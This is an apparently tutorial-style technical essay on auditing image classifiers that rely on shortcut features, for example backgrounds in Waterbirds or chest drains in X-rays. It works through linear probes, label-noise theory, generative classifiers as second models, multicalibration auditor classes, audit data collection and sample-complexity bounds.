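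Results are also weaker when the shortcut was not built into the data deliberately. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet network on images whose shape and texture suggested different objects, it classified them by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer on images with the texture removed raised this to 34.0%. In earlier work, training the entire network on such images had reached 81.4%. The frozen layers held some information about shape, but fitting a new last layer was much less effective than training the entire network.

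A probe that fails to improve on the original last layer is harder to interpret, because the network may have lost the causal feature or may already be using it well. Izmailov and colleagues often found no improvement on a set of chest X-rays with the chest-drain shortcut, and they take this to mean that the model already weighted its features correctly. Comparing the audited network with a reference network trained without the shortcut helps distinguish these cases. If both score well, the audited network's last layer is fine, and if only the reference network does, the audited network has lost the feature.

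### When the label is noisier than the shortcut

In Waterbirds and Dominoes the causal feature determines the label exactly. This is unusual in practice, because doctors mislabel scans and some photographs are ambiguous. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that this exact relationship is a large part of why the probes work.

Their theorem concerns a simple model of training. The label y is a signal from the causal feature plus random noise with variance σ_C². The shortcut is y plus its own noise, with variance σ_S². In deployment, only the noise remains in the shortcut. The network is linear and has two layers, one producing the representation and the other the prediction. It is trained on unlimited data to minimise squared error, and then the last layer is refitted on deployment data.

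Training does not ignore the causal feature in this model, because combining two noisy sources of information predicts y better than either does alone. The lowest training error is at a mixture that gives the causal feature the weight

α = σ_S² / (σ_C² + σ_S²)

and the shortcut the weight 1 − α. The noisier source gets less weight.

The theorem describes what happens when the last layer is refitted. If the causal feature is less noisy than the shortcut (σ_C < σ_S), the error after refitting is at most

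(1 + σ_C²/σ_S²) × the lowest possible error,

plus a term that shrinks towards zero as training continues. If the causal feature is noisier (σ_C > σ_S), the error after long training is at least

(1 + κ·σ_C²/(2σ_S²)) × the lowest possible error,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data and the learned weights. So when the shortcut is much cleaner than the causal feature, the refitted network can be many times worse than the best one.

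We can see where the ratio comes from by considering a network whose representation is a single number. After training, that number is α times the causal signal plus (1 − α) times the shortcut. In deployment the shortcut is pure noise, and the new last layer can only rescale the number. Multiplying by 1/α restores the causal signal to full strength, but leaves the shortcut's noise with a coefficient of (1 − α)/α, which equals σ_C²/σ_S². The added error variance is therefore (σ_C²/σ_S²)² × σ_S², or σ_C⁴/σ_S². Dividing this by the unavoidable variance σ_C² gives σ_C²/σ_S², the term in the upper bound.

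If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the causal feature and 0.3 in the shortcut, α is 0.9 and the added error is 11% of the unavoidable error. If the two values are swapped, α is 0.1 and full rescaling adds nine times the unavoidable error. A smaller rescaling would reduce the added error but recover less of the signal.

Because real networks are not linear, Ye and colleagues also experimented on Dominoes. They flipped some labels, varying the noise in each feature from 0 to 20%, and compared probes on a network pretrained on ImageNet before and after training it on the task. Training improved the probe by up to 6.7 percentage points when the causal feature was less noisy than the other. As the causal feature became noisier, the gain shrank and then became a loss, which reached 12 points in the worst setting.

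On Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the label in 5% of cases, training raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when all labels were correct. Training already lowered it with 6% of labels flipped, and with 10% flipped it lowered it by 5.5 points, to 87.6%. The feature had therefore become harder to read but had not disappeared. Features extracted from the pretrained network without using any labels did better, at 93.1%. CelebA was less sensitive to flipped labels, and training still helped slightly with 10% flipped.

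The theorem concerns squared error in linear networks with unlimited data. I don't expect its formulas to predict a real network's accuracy, but the experiments show an effect in the same direction. An audit's designer should therefore estimate how often the labels are wrong and how often the shortcut disagrees with them. If radiologists mislabel 10% of scans while a chest drain matches the recorded label in 95%, the favourable results on clean benchmarks are weak evidence about the model.

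### Stronger correlations and slower learning

The coloured-digit experiment suggested that the representation loses information as the correlation gets stronger. *Correct-N-Contrast* measured this more directly on the same kind of data by estimating the *mutual information* between the last hidden layer and both the digit class and the colour. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It found that as the correlation got stronger, the information about colour rose and the information about the digit fell. Worst-group accuracy could drop even while the digit information was still high.

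A loss of information about the digit is compatible with the probe results, because what remains can still be enough for a linear classifier. At a correlation of 95%, a refitted last layer was right 91.6% of the time on its worst group. The measurements also show that the loss is gradual, so a designer shouldn't treat the causal feature as simply present or absent.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, offer an explanation based on learning speed. Their inputs are strings of bits, and both the label and the shortcut depend on the *parity* of certain bits (whether the number of −1s is odd or even). Parity over more bits is harder to learn, so they could vary the difficulty of each feature separately from the strength of the correlation. Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the causal feature.

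They show why under the assumption that the network learns the shortcut completely first. The rest of the network then learns only from the errors that the shortcut leaves. In the two-feature example, a prediction from the shortcut is off by 0.05 in 95% of cases and by 0.95 in the other 5%, an average of 0.095. Without a shortcut, an untrained network would output 0.5 for everything and be off by 0.5 on average. The training signal for the causal feature is therefore 0.095/0.5 = 0.19 times as strong as it would otherwise be. In general, if the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction λ of cases, the factor is

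4λ(1 − λ).

It is 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. This fits the Dominoes results, where training on clothing or vehicles with a perfect shortcut added nothing to the control.

A weaker signal delays learning but doesn't necessarily prevent it. With unlimited fresh data, the networks of Qiu and colleagues eventually learned the causal feature perfectly even at a correlation of 99%, but they did worse with a limited dataset. Different neurons learned the two features, and those that specialised in the shortcut stopped receiving any training signal for the causal feature. A small network might therefore run out of neurons and never learn the causal feature. The separation also explains why refitting the last layer works, since the new layer can put less weight on the shortcut's neurons.

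*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also supports the view that timing and training settings matter. It proves, in a different simplified model, that a network learns the shortcut faster than the causal feature early in training if the shortcut is simple enough. The proof covers only early training, so it does not imply that the causal feature stays missing.

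Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, made networks more robust to shortcuts and increased the use of the causal feature in the last hidden layer. They measured how selectively individual neurons respond to each class, which differs from a probe's accuracy because a feature spread over many neurons could score low on selectivity and still be easy to decode. Two networks trained on the same data can differ in what they retain, so the designer has to test the specific model being audited.

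### From a probe score to an audit result

A good probe score does not guarantee that an auditor can mark the failure group accurately. Suppose an auditor applies the same rule as with the crude bird detector, but takes both the background and a yes-or-no reading of the bird from the representation. The reading is right with probability q. If the model outputs 0.95 for everything over water, the violation for photographs over water that read as landbirds is

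0.025·q·(−0.95) + 0.475·(1 − q)·(0.05) = −0.02375·(2q − 1).

A perfect reading of the causal feature recovers the entire error on landbirds over water, and a coin toss recovers none of it. The table applies some of the probe accuracies above to the two-feature example. These accuracies come from different datasets, so the table is only an illustration.

| Accuracy of the reading (q) | Where the figure comes from | Landbirds among the marked photographs | Model's prediction minus actual share of waterbirds | Violation |
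|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | Waterbirds, pretrained | 41% | 36 points | −0.020 |
| 87.6% | Waterbirds with 10% of labels flipped | 27% | 22 points | −0.018 |
| 61.4% | Dominoes with vehicles, control network | 8% | 3 points | −0.005 |
| 53.9% | Waterbirds, from random weights | 6% | 1 point | −0.002 |

In a test of whether the representation contains information about the bird, an accuracy of 61% would be clearly better than guessing. In an audit, the marked group would still consist almost entirely of correctly classified waterbirds, because waterbirds outnumber landbirds 19 to 1 over water. Its calibration gap of 3 points would pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

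The calculation assumes that the last layer ignores the reading of the bird. If the last layer uses the reading optimally, the audit finds nothing, as with any optimal last layer, but the model may still fail. When q = 92.9%, 59% of the photographs over water with the reading "landbird" show waterbirds in the original mix, so the optimal output is 0.59 and the model still classifies them as waterbirds. It therefore misclassifies every landbird over water, even though a probe fitted on balanced data would get 92.9% of them right. The optimal classification would change only if the reading were right more than 95% of the time, which would make it more reliable than the shortcut.

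A designer can detect this by fitting another probe on held-out data with the original mix. If this probe predicts no better than the existing last layer, but the balanced probe does much better on the worst group, an audit that uses the same representation and the original mix will probably pass even though the classifier fails on that group.

Refitting the last layer on balanced data has the opposite effect. In the example, the new layer would output 0.07 for photographs over water with the reading "landbird", but 59% of such photographs in the original mix show waterbirds. The repaired model would do better on the failure group but fail an audit on the original data by 52 points. A milder form of this conflict appears in accuracy, where refitting on Waterbirds lowered the average on the original mix from 98.1% to 94.2%.

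The test also requires someone to suspect the background already, because balancing the probe data takes labels for both the causal feature and the shortcut. If the balanced photographs contain another shortcut that nobody noticed, the probe can use it and score well even if the representation contains no information about the bird.

As with the stars and moons, the training data cannot determine which feature is causal when the two always agree. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training set with only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. If the task were renamed "classify the background", every label would stay the same, but the background would be causal and the bird would be the shortcut. The person who collects photographs of waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, and labels them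 by bird, supplies the missing information.

A good result on one dataset is poor evidence about a shortcut that nobody has identified. The same method recovered 99% accuracy for a second digit in Dominoes, 85% for hair colour in CelebA, and 54% for birds in a Waterbirds network trained from random weights. The original networks' worst-group accuracies, which were 0%, 39.8% and 6.9% respectively, would not have predicted that order.

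## Choosing the auditors' inputs and function class

The last layer is a sensible first input to try for the auditors, since the probes often found the causal feature there. Where the probes did not find it, the auditors need a different input.

### What the auditors read

The photograph contains all the information in the last layer, and usually more. The hidden part of a group's error disappears once the auditors' input determines who belongs to the group, because membership no longer varies among cases with the same input. The options differ in the resources they need and in which of the four causes of a missed group they remove, but none makes up for a lack of failing cases in the audit data.

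| What the auditors read | Cause it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model's last layer | None (it tests only whether the last layer uses its inputs well) | Very little, since the network already computes these vectors |
| An earlier layer | Representation, in part | Larger vectors, from which the bird may be harder to extract |
| The photograph | Representation | The auditors have to learn to recognise birds |
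| A second model's representation | Representation, if the second model kept what the first lost, and often a weak auditor class too | A second model, which may have learned the same shortcut |
| Recorded attributes | Input, if they include something the photograph lacks | Someone has to record them for every audit case |

Auditors on the last layer have a limitation that is easy to miss. Suppose the network ends in a logistic regression with weights w, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight on entry j of the representation is

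−E[ R_j · (Y − p(R)) ],

which is minus the violation of the auditor that reads only that entry. At the minimum, every slope is zero. A linear audit of a fully trained last layer on its own training data therefore always passes. Błasiok and colleagues cite earlier proofs of the general result, which is that minimising the loss of a linear model gives multiaccuracy for the features it reads but not multicalibration. The designer should use held-out cases, on which the slopes need not be zero, and auditors that are not linear.

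An earlier layer may retain information that the last layer discarded. To check, the designer can fit the probe to each layer separately and choose the layer with the highest worst-group accuracy.

Auditors that take the photograph as input need far more data than a probe does, as the failed attempt to retrain a whole network on the balanced Waterbirds photographs showed. Starting from a network pretrained on other images makes such an auditor much easier to train.

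Recorded attributes matter when the input lacks the relevant feature. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated outcomes that depend on five continuous features and two binary ones, which stand for gender and ethnicity. Compared with the baseline group, the other three groups have outcomes that are 0.7 lower, 0.8 higher and 0.5 higher. Ye and Li used *multicalibration boosting*, which starts from a simple model and repeatedly corrects the worst violation the auditors can find. When the auditors had neither the binary features nor a division of the cases by group, the average error within groups barely changed, even with decision trees as auditors. When the cases were divided by group, even auditors that could only add a constant made a noticeable difference. The continuous features are unrelated to the groups in the simulation, so the auditors had no proxy for group membership,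 and making them more flexible could not close the gap. Real data often contain such a proxy.

### Generative classifiers as a second model

A second model helps an audit most if it learned the causal feature and the first model did not. One candidate is a *generative classifier*. Instead of learning to predict the label from the photograph, as a standard classifier does, a generative classifier learns how probable each photograph is given each label. It then uses these probabilities and how common each label is to choose the most probable label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that having to model the whole photograph forces the classifier to learn about the bird as well as the background.

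Both kinds of classifier were trained from scratch on five benchmarks, without any information about the shortcuts. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, were used for images, and a small language model was used for text. The table shows average accuracy on data like the training set, then accuracy on the worst group or on data from a new setting.

| Benchmark | Standard classifier | Generative classifier |
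|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8%, 32.2% | 96.8%, 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4%, 50.5% | 91.2%, 69.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6%, 53.3% | 79.8%, 61.4% |
| Tissue slides, tested on a new hospital | 95.2%, 78.3% | 98.3%, 90.8% |
| Satellite images, tested on later years | 51.1%, 27.5% | 62.8%, 35.8% |

The generative classifier did better on the second figure every time, although on CivilComments it lost almost 11 points of average accuracy. To find out why, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each training example changed the model. In the standard classifier, the effect of comments that fit the shortcut soon fell to almost nothing. In the generative classifier, their effect stayed close to that of other comments. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that a learned shortcut weakens the training signal for the causal feature.

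Li and colleagues tested the generative classifier's predictions, but not whether its internal vectors would be good inputs for an auditor. One of their controls suggests some caution about using the vectors. When they trained a standard classifier to model the text of the comments as well as the label, its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same (35.4% against 35.7%), so learning to model the input was not enough by itself to improve it. It is safer to give the auditor the generative classifier's predicted label.

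The two-feature example shows how much a second model's labels could help an auditor. Suppose the auditor marks the photographs over water that the generative classifier labels as landbirds, and that this classifier is right on 79.4% of photographs with mismatched backgrounds and 97.7% of the others, which averages 96.8% in the example's mix. Landbirds then make up 65% of the marked photographs, on which the shortcut model's prediction is 60 points too high. The violation is −0.018, about three quarters of the total error on landbirds over water. If the second model is the standard classifier instead, the same calculation gives a gap of 12 points and a violation of −0.006. Even a second model with the same weakness helps somewhat, because it doesn't make exactly the same mistakes.

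Generative classifiers need a lot of computation to run, since the image version has to remove noise from each photograph many times for each possible label. Li and colleagues call the amount impractically high at present. That matters less for an audit, which needs only one pass over a limited set of cases, and training took two to three days on a single graphics processor.

Generative classifiers can also perform poorly when the causal feature is noisy, which would affect an audit. In a simulation where the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time, a simple generative method performed equally well on matching and mismatched cases as long as the causal feature had little noise (a standard deviation of 0.15). When Li and colleagues raised the noise to 0.6, the method did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of case. They conclude that generative classifiers rely most on whichever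 feature predicts the label most consistently. If doctors often mislabel scans and the chest drain is a more reliable guide to the recorded label, a generative auditor would tend to rely on the drain.

### What the auditors compute

Suppose the representation contains both S and C, but the last layer uses only S, as might happen when training stops early. An audit of this model can take two forms. A *class-probability audit* compares the predicted probability that the bird is a waterbird with whether it is one. A *confidence audit* compares the model's confidence in its chosen answer, which is 0.95 for every photograph, with whether that answer is right. Confidence audits are common when there are many classes or when the model gives free-form answers.

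| Auditor | Violation, confidence audit | Violation, class-probability audit |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0 | 0 |
| Water background (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbirds (C) | 0 | +0.0475 |
| Failure group (S ≠ C) | −0.0475 | 0 |
| Landbirds over water only | −0.02375 | −0.02375 |

A linear auditor on S and C is a weighted sum of the first three rows, and its violation is the same weighted sum of their violations. Those are all zero in the confidence audit, so the linear auditor's violation is zero for any weights. The model is right on 95% of photographs over water, 95% over land, 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds, so the problem shows up only in groups defined by both background and bird type.

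In the class-probability audit, a linear auditor on C easily finds the error. The failure group as a whole has zero violation only because the errors in its two halves cancel.

A short calculation connects the two audits. When the model predicts "waterbird", correctness minus confidence is the same as outcome minus prediction. When it predicts "landbird", the two have opposite signs. So for any auditor a,

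E[ a · (correct − confidence) ] = E[ a · (2S − 1) · (Y − p) ],

because 2S − 1 is +1 when the model predicts a waterbird and −1 when it predicts a landbird. If a marks the failure group, then a · (2S − 1) is +1 for landbirds over water, −1 for waterbirds over land and 0 elsewhere, which is simply S − C. The auditor that has to be nonlinear in the confidence audit is linear in the class-probability audit, because the predicted class has already supplied the combination.

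The designer should therefore audit class probabilities wherever the model provides them. If only confidence is available, it helps to split the cases by predicted class and audit each part separately. Among photographs classified as waterbirds, the auditor C then has a violation of 0.475 × 0.05 = 0.024, so it can now detect the error.

In the class-probability audit, the auditors should also be able to use the score, so that the errors in the two halves of the failure group can't cancel. The usual method is to sort scores into buckets. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) avoids choosing buckets by giving its decision trees the model's continuous output as an extra feature. Ye and Li found that using more buckets had little effect on the average error within groups in their simulations. But each of their groups had an error mostly in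 one direction, so little could cancel, and their finding should not be applied to shortcut failures, where cancellation is the main difficulty.

The worst group may also differ from one score to the next. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. In a small version of it, a model outputs ten different scores, 0.1 to 1.0, each for a tenth of the cases, and is calibrated at every score. Each score has one group, made up of exactly the cases with that score whose outcome is 1. No single group has a violation above 0.025, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.05. But choosing the worst group at each score and adding up the violations gives 0.165. The paper calls the stronger requirement, that this sum be small, *strict multicalibration*. An image classifier with many animal classes could have this pattern if each animal has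 its own misleading background. An audit can check for it by letting the auditor choose a different group at each score.

### Trees and combinations of features

An auditor class for confidence audits must include functions that combine features. Depth-two decision trees are the simplest such class, since one split on the background and one on the bird identify the failure group.

The usual way of fitting a tree can still miss the right auditor, even though the function class contains it. Fitting programs choose one question at a time and keep whichever reduces the error most. In the confidence audit, asking first about either the background or the bird gives two halves in which the model is right 95% of the time. Neither question reduces the error, so a program that requires an improvement at every step stops immediately. A program that has to continue will probably ask first about one of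 the hundreds of irrelevant entries in the representation, because chance patterns make some of them appear to reduce the error slightly.

The class-probability audit does not have this problem. Asking about the bird first gives average errors of +0.095 for waterbirds and −0.095 for landbirds, and a second question about the background then separates out the failing cases. In a confidence audit, the designer can make the predicted class the first question or test every pair of features. Testing every pair takes much more computation, since a representation with 2,048 entries has about 2.1 million pairs, and a search over so many candidates needs precautions against chance findings.

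### How large the class should be relative to the model

A richer class detects more groups, but it is harder for the model to satisfy. Dwork and colleagues proved a lower bound on the size of a multiaccurate model relative to its auditors, so in some cases no model much more efficient than the auditors can satisfy them. An audit with auditors much larger than the model may therefore find violations that no model of that size could avoid. These are still real errors, but fixing them may require a larger model.

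Błasiok and colleagues cover the opposite case. They prove that, for most network sizes, a network with nearly the lowest loss possible for its size passes an audit by smaller networks. The proof uses the idea that correcting a violation can lower the loss.

1. Take a model with n nodes and an auditor with k nodes whose violation is β. Adding β times the auditor's weight to each prediction lowers the squared loss by at least β².
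2. A network can contain both the model and the auditor. It needs n + k nodes, plus two more to keep the output between 0 and 1.
3. If the model's loss is within ε of the lowest possible for n nodes, then β² is at most ε plus the difference between the lowest loss for n nodes and the lowest loss for n + k + 2 nodes.
4. The lowest loss starts at 1 or less, never rises as networks grow and never falls below 0. It can therefore fall by more than α over a step of k + 2 nodes at most 1/α times in any sequence of such steps. There are k + 2 possible starting points, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are exceptions.
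5. For every other size, β is at most √(α + ε).

The proof uses a property of neural networks in the step from n to n + k + 2. A linear model plus a nonlinear auditor is not a linear model, so the argument doesn't work for logistic regression.

The bound on exceptional sizes is smaller for accurate models. The fourth step counts from the largest possible loss, which is 1. If the lowest loss is already 0.0475, the loss of the shortcut model, it can fall by at most that much, so the number of exceptions among larger networks is at most 0.0475 × (k + 2)/α. For auditors of 100 nodes and a violation small enough to rule out the error on landbirds over water, that is about 8,600 sizes instead of 180,000. Błasiok and colleagues also show that a penalty on network size removes the exceptions. For a simpler family of models, in which each function depends on a limited number of input bits, they prove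 that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. A better bound for networks would therefore have to use something that this proof does not.

An audit is still needed despite this theorem, which assumes that training comes close to the lowest loss any network of that size could achieve with unlimited data and computing power. A shortcut model is a typical example of training that falls short of this. Its loss is 0.0475, while a network that recognised the birds would have a loss of zero. Błasiok and colleagues say they know of no experiments that measure how well large networks trained on huge datasets are multicalibrated. In the simulations of Ye and Li, random forests often had a lower overall error than linear models but a larger error within groups, so better accuracy is not a reliable sign of multicalibration.

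The theorem also applies to only one distribution of cases. If the training photographs never show a bird against an unusual background, a network can meet the theorem's conditions and still fail on a landbird over water.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration* calls a model's loss *saturated* if correction by the auditor class could lower it by at most a small amount, ε. It proves that the multicalibration error is then at most the square root of ε plus a rounding term. The paper checks this condition on real tree ensembles, which is an advantage over a theorem about the best possible network. A designer can run a similar test by fitting a correction with the auditors and measuring how much it lowers the loss on new data. The square root makes this test demanding for small groups. To rule out a violation of 0.02375, the designer has to show that no correction would lower the loss by more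 than 0.00056, a small difference to measure when the loss itself is 0.0475.

### The class searched and the class calibrated

Ye and Li distinguish the class an audit searches from the class for which it establishes calibration, which can be larger. The violation of a weighted sum of auditors is the same weighted sum of their violations. So if every auditor in the searched class has violation zero, the guarantee also covers every weighted sum of them, even though the audit never tested those sums.

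How much this adds depends on the class. Sums of linear functions of S and C are still linear, so the guarantee covers nothing new. The same is true for a fixed list of groups, where the sums only change the weight on each group. Sums of decision trees can extend the guarantee. Ye and Li note that a sum of T trees with d levels of questions can divide the cases into as many as (2^d)^T cells, so ten trees with two levels each could produce about a million.

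Trees with a single split are an exception that matters for shortcuts. A sum of them can take any shape in each feature separately, but it can't make the effect of the background depend on the bird. In the confidence audit of the two-feature example, every such sum has zero violation, so boosting these trees won't detect the failure group, however many rounds it runs.

With a nonzero tolerance, the guarantee for sums is weaker and depends on how well the audit searches. Ye and Li assume that each round finds an auditor that achieves at least a fraction κ of the largest violation available in the larger class. They also divide each violation by the auditor's size, which for a group is the square root of its share of cases. If boosting stops when this ratio falls below α, then in large samples the violation of any function in the larger class is at most

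2α/κ × (size of the function).

Landbirds over water are 2.5% of cases, so their size, the square root of that share, is 0.158. At α = 0.05 the bound is 0.016/κ, which rules out the shortcut model's violation of 0.02375 only if κ is above two thirds. Nobody can determine κ from a passed audit. In the confidence audit, κ is zero for the failed tree search, which returns an auditor with no violation. Boosting then stops at once, and the theorem does not apply.

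Dividing the violation by the auditor's size is useful in any audit because it makes small groups with large errors much easier to notice, though estimates for small groups are also noisier. For landbirds over water, the raw violation is 0.02375, which passes at a tolerance of 0.05, but the ratio is 0.150, which fails.

Even a very large class contains only functions of the auditors' inputs. Ye and Li prove that, in the limit, boosting reaches the model with the lowest loss among those the corrections can produce. If the auditors read the last layer and their sums can approximate any function of it, the result is the best predictor that uses only that layer, and the hidden part of the error remains. If they read the photograph or a second model, the limit changes accordingly.

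Ye and Li tested which functions work best for groups that nobody had specified. They defined several groups by nonlinear rules on two of the continuous features and compared auditors that could add a constant, a linear function or a decision tree. Trees reduced the error much more than the other two, which reduced it only slightly. They recommend choosing auditors that match the groups or shifts the designer expects, and trees when little is known in advance. Their simulations had seven features, while a network's representation has thousands. Chance patterns will be more common with that many features, so the advantage of trees may be smaller in practice. For a suspected shortcut, it is safer to match the auditor to the expected groups by combining a reading of the shortcut with a reading of the causal feature, and to fix this choice before the audit begins.

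## Collecting audit data and running the audit

An auditor that combines the background with the bird finds nothing if every bird in the audit data stands in front of its usual background. The designer should therefore tabulate the label against the suspected shortcut before fitting any auditor, to count the cases in which they disagree. A random sample of 2,000 photographs from the two-feature example contains about 50 of landbirds over water and about 50 of waterbirds on land.

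If both counts are zero, correcting the model on these data would make it worse. Every photograph over water then shows a waterbird, so the prediction of 0.95 looks 5 points too low. Raising it to 1 would make the model give every landbird over water a 100% chance of being a waterbird.

### Where the disagreeing cases can come from

The most direct source of audit data is the population the training data came from. If a random sample of 2,000 contains no disagreeing cases, they make up less than 0.15% of that population, with 95% confidence. The sample provides no evidence about other populations.

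When disagreeing cases exist but are rare, labelling them takes the most effort. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that a learner can draw inputs easily and that outcomes are harder to obtain, and an audit's designer can often exploit the same difference. For example, the designer could run the crude bird detector, which is right 80% of the time, over unlabelled photographs and label only those with a water background that it classifies as landbirds. About 17% of these show landbirds, so 300 labels would yield about 52 landbirds over water, compared with about eight from labelling 300 random photographs. However, the result covers only the landbirds that the detector recognises, and the fifth that it misses may also be the hardest for other models.

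Data from another site may have a different mix of cases. For example, a hospital that usually takes the X-ray before inserting a chest drain would supply sick patients without drains. But its scanners and patients may also differ in other ways, so a violation found there could have a cause other than the shortcut.

The designer can also make the missing cases, as Sagawa and colleagues did by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. This produces as many cases as needed, each with a known bird and background. However, the audit's conclusion then applies to pasted pictures, and the model may respond to the edges of the cut-out as well as to the bird.

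Deliberate collection changes the mix of photographs, so the audit tests the classifier's predictions on a different population. In a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, half the photographs over water show landbirds, so even an auditor that marks only the water background finds predictions 45 points too high. That finding is correct for the balanced mix, but in the original mix the same auditor finds no error. To audit for the original mix, the designer should give each matching photograph a weight of 1.9 and each mismatched one a weight of 0.1.

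### The algorithm

With the data in hand, the audit proceeds as follows.

1. Take data that the model did not train on, and divide them into a search part, a check part and a test part.
2. Sort the cases into bins by the model's score, for example ten bins of width 0.1.
3. In each bin, use the search part to fit an auditor to outcome minus prediction.
4. Compute that auditor's violation on the check part.
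5. If the violation exceeds the threshold, correct the model. Add the average of outcome minus prediction among the marked cases to each of their predictions, and cut off anything outside 0 to 1.
6. Sort the cases into bins again, because the corrected scores have moved, and go back to step 3.
7. Stop when no bin has a violation above the threshold, and measure the remaining violations on the test part.

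Someone who only wants to know whether the model has a violation can stop after step 4. The later steps are for developers who want to repair it.

Step 1 leaves out the training data because, as Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, networks usually fit them too closely for the algorithm to find anything to correct. The parts also have to be independent of each other. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) assign whole hospitals to one part or another so that related patients never appear in more than one part. Splitting leaves few cases from small groups in each part. For example, if a 2,000-case sample is split into three equal parts, each contains about 17 landbirds over water.

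Because of step 6, the bins in each round depend on the results of earlier rounds, so the check part gradually stops being independent evidence. Fresh data for every round would solve this but would require many labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the check reveals. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a group, and the check returns a number only if that prediction is far off. Otherwise it confirms that the prediction is close. A little random noise in the answers also limits how much they can depend on any single case. A designer who skips these precautions should rely only on the test part for the final figures.

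In the bin at 0.95, 83% of the photographs that the crude bird detector labels as landbirds show waterbirds, so step 5 lowers their prediction to 0.83. Of the other photographs over water, 98.7% show waterbirds, and a further round can raise their prediction to 0.987. After the same corrections over land, the model's average squared loss falls from 0.0475 to 0.043. The model still classifies every landbird over water as a waterbird, since 0.83 is well above one half.

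Each correction lowers the squared loss, so the loop always ends. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) proves that its version of the loop makes at most 4D/ε² corrections, where D is the initial average squared distance from the benchmark and ε is the tolerance. For the shortcut model, D is 0.0475, so the bound is 76 corrections at a tolerance of 0.05 and 475 at 0.02.

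Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibrating a model need not reduce its accuracy much. Any increase in the average squared distance from the benchmark is less than 6α, where α is their tolerance. At α = 0.05 this bound is 0.3, but a model that outputs one half for everything has an average squared distance of at most 0.25. The guarantee is therefore informative only at much smaller tolerances.

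### Why the search can miss a violation

The difficult part is in step 3. For any one bin, each case in it can be labeled (prediction − outcome)/2, and every case outside it 0. In the bin at 0.95, landbirds get 0.475 and waterbirds get −0.025. A group on which the model errs is then a rule that correlates with these labels, and finding such a rule is weak agnostic learning.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that an algorithm that could quickly multicalibrate a model for some class of groups, for any outcomes, would solve weak agnostic learning for that class. If the labels correlate with some rule in the class, the sign of the algorithm's predictions will correlate with the labels too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can do this quickly for every class, and the running time has to grow with some power of the number of groups.

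An audit therefore has to rely on imperfect searches, like the tree-fitting program that stopped immediately in the confidence audit. A designer can measure how often a search fails by planting errors. The designer shifts the predictions by a known amount for cases with a chosen combination of two features, runs the search, and counts how often it flags the right group. Modenesi and colleagues evaluate their audit this way. In 15 of 17 simulated scenarios with an error for one demographic group, their audit located the error better than the strongest alternative grouping.

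*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* avoids this difficulty by assuming a routine that always returns the best-fitting auditor for any weighted set of cases. Even with this routine, estimating a finished model's multicalibration error can be hard. The usual definition applies one auditor to all the bins and adds up the absolute errors it finds in each. The same auditor may mark cases whose predictions are too high in one bin and too low in another, so an exact search has to try every combination of signs, which takes 1,024 runs of the routine for ten bins and over a million for twenty. The paper proves that for some classes of auditors, no fast method can estimate the error even roughly unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

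Using a separate auditor in each bin, as in step 3, removes this obstacle. It takes two runs per bin, or 40 for twenty bins, and tests a stronger requirement, much like the strict multicalibration of Dwork and colleagues, but it needs more data. If d is the VC dimension of the auditor class, m the number of bins and ε the accuracy, a sufficient sample size grows like m·d/ε² with separate auditors and like (d + m)/ε² with a single one.

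### How many cases the audit needs

Learning a multicalibrated model takes more data than estimating the error of an existing one. The same paper gives an algorithm that needs about d/ε³ samples, whereas the original method's requirement grows as 1/ε⁷. The paper also proves that, when d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that accesses the class only through a reasonable number of runs of the routine can do much better. A learner that can list all the auditors needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples.

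These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but they give a sense of scale. For linear auditors on a representation with 2,048 entries, d is 2,049. The paper's auditors have weight 1 inside a group and −1 outside, and with this convention the auditor for landbirds over water has an error of 0.0475. With ε set to 0.0475, d/ε² is about 900,000 and d/ε³ is about 19 million, both far above the size of a 2,000-case audit.

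A few cases can confirm a large violation, but showing that no auditor in a rich class can find one takes an enormous sample. If the predicted 0.95 probability of a waterbird were right, the chance that three marked photographs over water all show landbirds would be 1 in 8,000. Even after a search through a million candidate groups, six such photographs would be convincing if the auditor marked no others. A crude auditor needs more because most of the photographs it marks are correctly classified.

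### How the tolerance hides a small group

The violation on landbirds over water is 0.02375, which passes at a tolerance of 0.05. At that tolerance, a group whose predictions are all off by 0.95 can make up as much as 5.3% of the population and still pass. At a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 1.1%.

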